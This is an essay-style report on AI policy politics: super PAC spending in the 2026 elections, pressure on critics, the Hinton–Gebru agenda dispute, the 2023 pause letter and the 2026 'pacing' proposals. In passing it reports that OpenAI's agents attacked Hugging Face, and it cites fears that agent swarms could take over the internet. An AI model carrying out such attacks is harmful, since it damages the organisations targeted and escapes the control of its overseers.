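Most of the money for Bores came from Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation. Scripps News found that Public First Action, one of the network's groups, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By late June, groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by their opponents, according to Fortune (2026). The totals below come from NDTV Profit, whose figure for Public First's spending comes from the group itself.

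| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is not good evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in close races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network and a related committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Public First spent almost a quarter of its money on Bores, who lost, as did several Republicans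 it supported. But it helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers, organisers, policy experts and "everyday people", according to Common Dreams, but that description doesn't identify its largest donors. Its campaigns against Gomez and Flint used the same method as Leading the Future's campaign against Bores.

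Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the super PAC Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Zac Moffatt, one of the super PAC's strategists, says it supports candidates who understand the need for national rules. Both descriptions can be accurate. Attack ads are legal and a politician can answer them in public, so they are less coercive than a demand for her private messages. But a legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores could decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even if the super PAC had never contacted her.

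### Who fell silent?

The best-known targets of the subpoenas and advertisements kept speaking publicly. Calvin told the *San Francisco Standard* about his subpoena in September 2025 but withheld most of the story until the governor had signed SB 53. He said he wanted people to argue about the bill rather than about Encode and OpenAI. His thread then spread widely, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, publicly accused the company of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Johnston was still giving interviews about his subpoena months later. He wrote that it might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

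Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Bores became nationally known because Leading the Future had made him its main target. The campaign against him also angered OpenAI staff. Brockman had planned to give the super PAC another $25 million, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after massive pushback from employees. The employees changed what one of their leaders did with his own money, and few warnings about safety can be shown to have had a similar effect. The investor Ron Conway, another donor, said in October that he would not give again.

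Some politicians who took the super PAC's help did not adopt its position. The super PAC spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

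The people most likely to have gone quiet are harder to find. They would include a former OpenAI employee who stopped replying to a nonprofit after reading that the company had demanded its emails, or a small charity that decided not to file a court brief. A legislator can also give in silently, because an AI bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and an opponent only has to let it stall. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

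## Whose concerns define the agenda?

People who are free to speak about AI are not all listened to equally. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton's sudden fame started an argument about who sets the agenda, meaning who influences which problems the public and governments treat as important. Some researchers said that fear of extinction was drawing attention away from people AI was already harming, and others replied that nothing could matter more than extinction.

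### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, news organisations around the world reported his warning that machines might become cleverer than people and take over. Two years earlier, Timnit Gebru had published a paper warning about language models, after losing her job at Google in a dispute over it. On CNN, Hinton said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his.

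Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, about that remark. Whittaker had criticised Hinton for not supporting Gebru and her colleagues when they took risks at Google. She found it stunning that anyone could say the harms already affecting Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs were not existential. She added that the people who raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI had mostly been women, particularly women of colour, and that it was notable "who seems easy to ignore".

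*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023) reports that when Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia, entered the field, she noticed that almost nobody at its conferences was Black. Hinton told the magazine that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity.

Hinton ranks dangers by their size. If AI had even a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, more than almost any other harm could cause. But working on the biggest danger is not always the best use of the next hour. If nobody knows how to reduce that 1 per cent, while an audit of a benefits system would stop it from wrongly rejecting a thousand families, the audit achieves more. The ranking also doesn't resolve Whittaker's original complaint, because Hinton could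 have thought Gebru's subject less important than his own and still objected to how Google treated her.

Whittaker uses "existential" for a threat to the life or livelihood of particular people, while Hinton uses it for a threat to the species. Her point about who gets heard could be right even if Hinton is right about extinction, but it is hard to prove. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and he spoke five months after ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to language models. Gebru's paper came out when few people outside the industry had used one. Her departure from Google still made international news, and more than 2,000 of the company's employees signed a letter supporting her. A researcher trying to separate the effect of sex and race from that of fame and timing would have to compare coverage of equally senior people who gave similar warnings in the same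 month.

### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories wanted AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces much of the text. The signatories asked whether people should automate away every job, "including the fulfilling ones", or build minds that might replace humans. They wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come.

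Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied within days through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded after leaving Google. They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic images and text, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this omission on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

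They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who think of a chatbot as a mind will blame it, rather than the company that built it, for its errors. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them responsible for what their products produce. They agreed that technology leaders should not decide alone, but they also distrusted academics who were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, migrants and the workers who develop trauma from filtering models' outputs.

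Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, was by then at Hugging Face. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The pause letter's signatories and its critics disagreed less about what to do than about why. The letter mentioned jobs and propaganda, so critics overstated how completely it ignored present harms. A pause would have stopped companies from building ever larger models, which the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had warned against. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their models' architectures, and worried safety researchers at OpenAI wanted something similar in 2026.

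On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement along with Hinton and more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023). They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories of that sentence did not ask companies to do anything, so a chief executive could sign it out of real fear and keep training models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a coherent reason for signing one text and not the other. When executives signed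 only the sentence, their companies publicly accepted the gravest danger on the critics' list without accepting any limit on their work.

### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the case against the extinction agenda in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). They began with AGI, which many companies pursue but nobody has precisely defined. An engineer can test a bridge or a program that reads X-rays because she knows what it is for. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions it has to meet.

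Gebru and Torres then asked why so many capable people want to build AGI. They attributed this to a set of overlapping movements that they called TESCREAL, after the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but Gebru and Torres traced their hopes for improved or artificial successors to humanity back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefiting humanity. On this view, those who want to build AGI quickly and those who warn that it could kill everyone share most of their assumptions. Gebru and Torres recommended building systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

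Some of their opponents had criticized the acronym TESCREAL before the paper appeared. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that it presented people who often quarrel as a single plot and overlooked those on the political left. Ozy Brennan similarly argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the people it groups together hold conflicting beliefs.

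The history also can't show whether the danger is real. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, but correlation still works. People can also fear extinction without caring about the distant future, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today. The argument about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history. Many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise have reached a similar conclusion. Jacob Coxon, for example, testified that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system.

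### How a small community builds its knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which *First Monday* published the same year. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. They examined four of these habits and institutions: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

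They argued that these reinforce one another. A student who reads about extinction on a forum may take career advice from an organisation linked to it, enter an essay competition that other members judge, and then find a job at an AI company or in government. There she can cite the community's forecasts to officials, who may take them for independent evidence. As members spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, the community gains a steady influence on public debate without controlling any of these institutions.

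Suppose ten people estimate when AGI will arrive. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates cancels out much of the error. If they all read the same forum, their errors are likely to be correlated, and averaging helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two forecasters' errors, the ten estimates carry only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

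In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise calls AI safety "a very small world". The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports him. Hindustan Times reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on it under contract to METR, which has since hired him. OpenAI's technical contact, Tomek Korbak, belonged to the same circle of researchers. People who know each other this well may share blind spots, but their shared training also let two nonprofits start a difficult technical investigation within weeks.

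Ahmed and her colleagues described how the safety community produces its claims, which is a reason to check the claims carefully but not to think they are false. Researchers on present-day harms have their own conferences, donors and favourite journals, and a similar study of them might find some of the same circularity. The safety community's central worry has also spread well beyond it, judging by the AI Impacts surveys of ordinary AI researchers.

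### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Gebru and her colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was dangerous "to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of apocalypse. The idea that one subject can push out another fits a long tradition of research on the press. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and the answers matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly. If people can attend to only a few issues, more coverage of extinction should leave less attention for discrimination.

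*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. All then said how worried they were about various risks.

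The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every case, these harms worried them considerably more than catastrophe did. Because that concern started high, it had room to fall, and a sample of this size would probably have revealed a large drop.

The result is more credible because Emma Hoes seems to have had little sympathy for the extinction agenda. She announced the study by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses annoyance at that phrase but accepts the finding, and suggests that any bias of hers would have favored the opposite result. The post argues that one worry about AI usually makes people more open to others. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University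 of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

But the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments only had to rate their concern. Someone can be very worried about two dangers at once, while a government has to divide its staff between them. Suppose the head of a regulator has ten people working on discrimination and ten on loss of control. After a summer of alarming news, she moves five from the first job to the second. In a survey she would say that she was as concerned about discrimination as ever, yet half the work on it would have stopped. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is very different from following months of coverage. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public care less about other harms, but they can't show how those warnings affect officials, editors or donors.

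Two studies of news coverage offer indirect evidence, though neither measured whether stories about extinction replaced stories about discrimination. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 British news articles about AI from 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov and colleagues, examined 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, journalists quoted experts and political leaders more and associated AI more closely with danger. Coverage also rose tenfold, so a subject could have lost half its share and still received five times as much coverage as before.

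Guest lists are better evidence for critics of the extinction agenda. The British government invited about 100 people to Bletchley Park in November 2023 for its AI Safety Summit, which focused on the most advanced models. More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity and said its organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The exclusion was not complete, because the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had co-founded, attended.

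In May of that year, a US Senate panel heard from Altman, an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus. In July it heard from Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all three of whom warned of severe dangers from future systems. The July witnesses suited a hearing about those dangers, but none of them came to speak for people who had already lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm.

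Companies have often had better access to policymakers than critics worried about extinction or critics worried about discrimination. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and its trade associations, 12 were with civil society, and one was with academics and research institutes.

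Policies of the period addressed both agendas, so neither seems to have simply displaced the other. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and directed federal agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms in housing and criminal justice. The EU's AI Act has rules for both hiring software and models that might escape human control. If extinction did dominate the agenda in 2023, it did so only briefly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was a defeat for both groups, and the summit series that began at Bletchley changed its name to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

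### How "pacing" reached the chief executives

The word "pacing" became prominent in the debate again in 2026, this time from a less familiar source. In an October letter to OpenAI, Jasmine Wang and her two dismissed colleagues wrote that she had coined the term while at the company. KJZZ bases its account on that letter. "Pace" is an ordinary word, so others may have used it in the same way before her.

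The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition "a deadly race" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down if they wanted to survive.

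In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, Zvi credits the letter's success partly to its vocabulary. By 2026 "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" each had committed opponents, but "pacing" did not. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until someone can turn it off.

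This agenda came partly from company leaders. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Altman spoke of pacing on a podcast the day it appeared. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body, with support from Altman and Musk. OpenAI had already raised the idea of limiting growth in a 2023 statement, which the pause letter quoted back to the company. The employees did not have to convert hostile managers, but they gave their leaders a shared word and proof that many staff would support them.

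The leaders went further in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after Sloan's post. That weekend Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

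Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He linked to the staff letter when he used its phrase, but did not list the letter or Coxon among his reasons. They could still have influenced him, since a chief executive may prefer not to say that his employees changed his mind. The attack could also have influenced the staff, Coxon and Amodei independently.

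Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies let evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with rivals such as China. Altman backed him and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

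Musk's version would leave out what the July signatories feared most, which was AI systems that build better AI systems. If a company withholds a powerful model from customers but uses it internally to develop its successor, the public sees slower progress while the dangerous work continues.

By the end of November Amodei had turned the idea into an outline for legislation, and the details changed again.

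| When | Who | What pacing meant | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Preparing tools to slow automated AI research | Nothing yet |
| September | Amodei | Slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up | Admit evaluators, then accept common limits |
| September | Musk | Keeping some new capabilities from the public | Delay releases |
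| 30 November | Amodei | Legal limits on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds for stronger models | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted regulators to be able to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for the safety thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

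Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones, but set it at 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost Anthropic much, although shares in a newly listed company can rise for many reasons.

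The meaning of "pacing" changed in two ways. It became more urgent, because the July signatories had asked for the ability to slow down and Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. A company's chief executive also defined it, in a form his company could accept. Wang had asked for time for safety research to catch up. A 14-day wait gives researchers some time, but no evidence shows that it is enough.

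### Who objects to the new agenda

Karpf, who has long criticised the writings of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his September proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing. He is also sceptical of evaluators with desks at the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills who earn far more, and Karpf expects her to apply for a job there eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

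Amodei addresses part of this in his November outline, where he now says that self-regulation is not enough and that embedded evaluators should be compulsory. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the outline but finds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He also wants Amodei to explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and to say whether he would favour a pause if every country and company joined it. China's absence from a pause is a reason not to act alone, but that reason doesn't apply to an agreement that includes China.

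Others reject pacing altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Once the heads of the leading companies call for pacing, a few weeks' delay looks reasonable and a ban looks extreme, as the six-month pause did in 2023. The companies can therefore influence the outcome by choosing which word everyone argues over, even while conceding that the danger is real.

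Casar and Sanders also make the division of 2023 less clear. Both are on the American left, where many people first approached AI as an issue of workers' rights and corporate power, and both now treat superintelligence as part of the same problem. Gebru and Torres wanted companies to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. A ban on superintelligence would push companies in that direction, whatever its sponsors think of longtermism.

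Present-day harms have a small place in the pacing proposals. The tests Amodei wants the law to require cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, but not discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. A law about extreme dangers doesn't have to cover everything, and the liability he supports would help some people AI has already harmed. But they would have to sue after the harm occurred, while regulators would check for the extreme dangers in advance.

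The New York City Council's hearing on 5 October had a similar emphasis. The witnesses who drew attention were two former employees, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, and representatives of the leading companies. Neither group includes current employees who speak only for themselves or people whom an AI system has wrongly rejected for a job. The hearing was about rogue AI, so the council had reason to invite people who knew about that subject, which largely determined the choice of witnesses. A fair measure of the council's priorities would therefore count its hearings on each danger as well as the people who spoke at them.

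The same council had already acted on discrimination in 2021, when it passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not tell which. Discrimination was on the council's agenda before ChatGPT was released, but job applicants still had little information about the software used to assess them.
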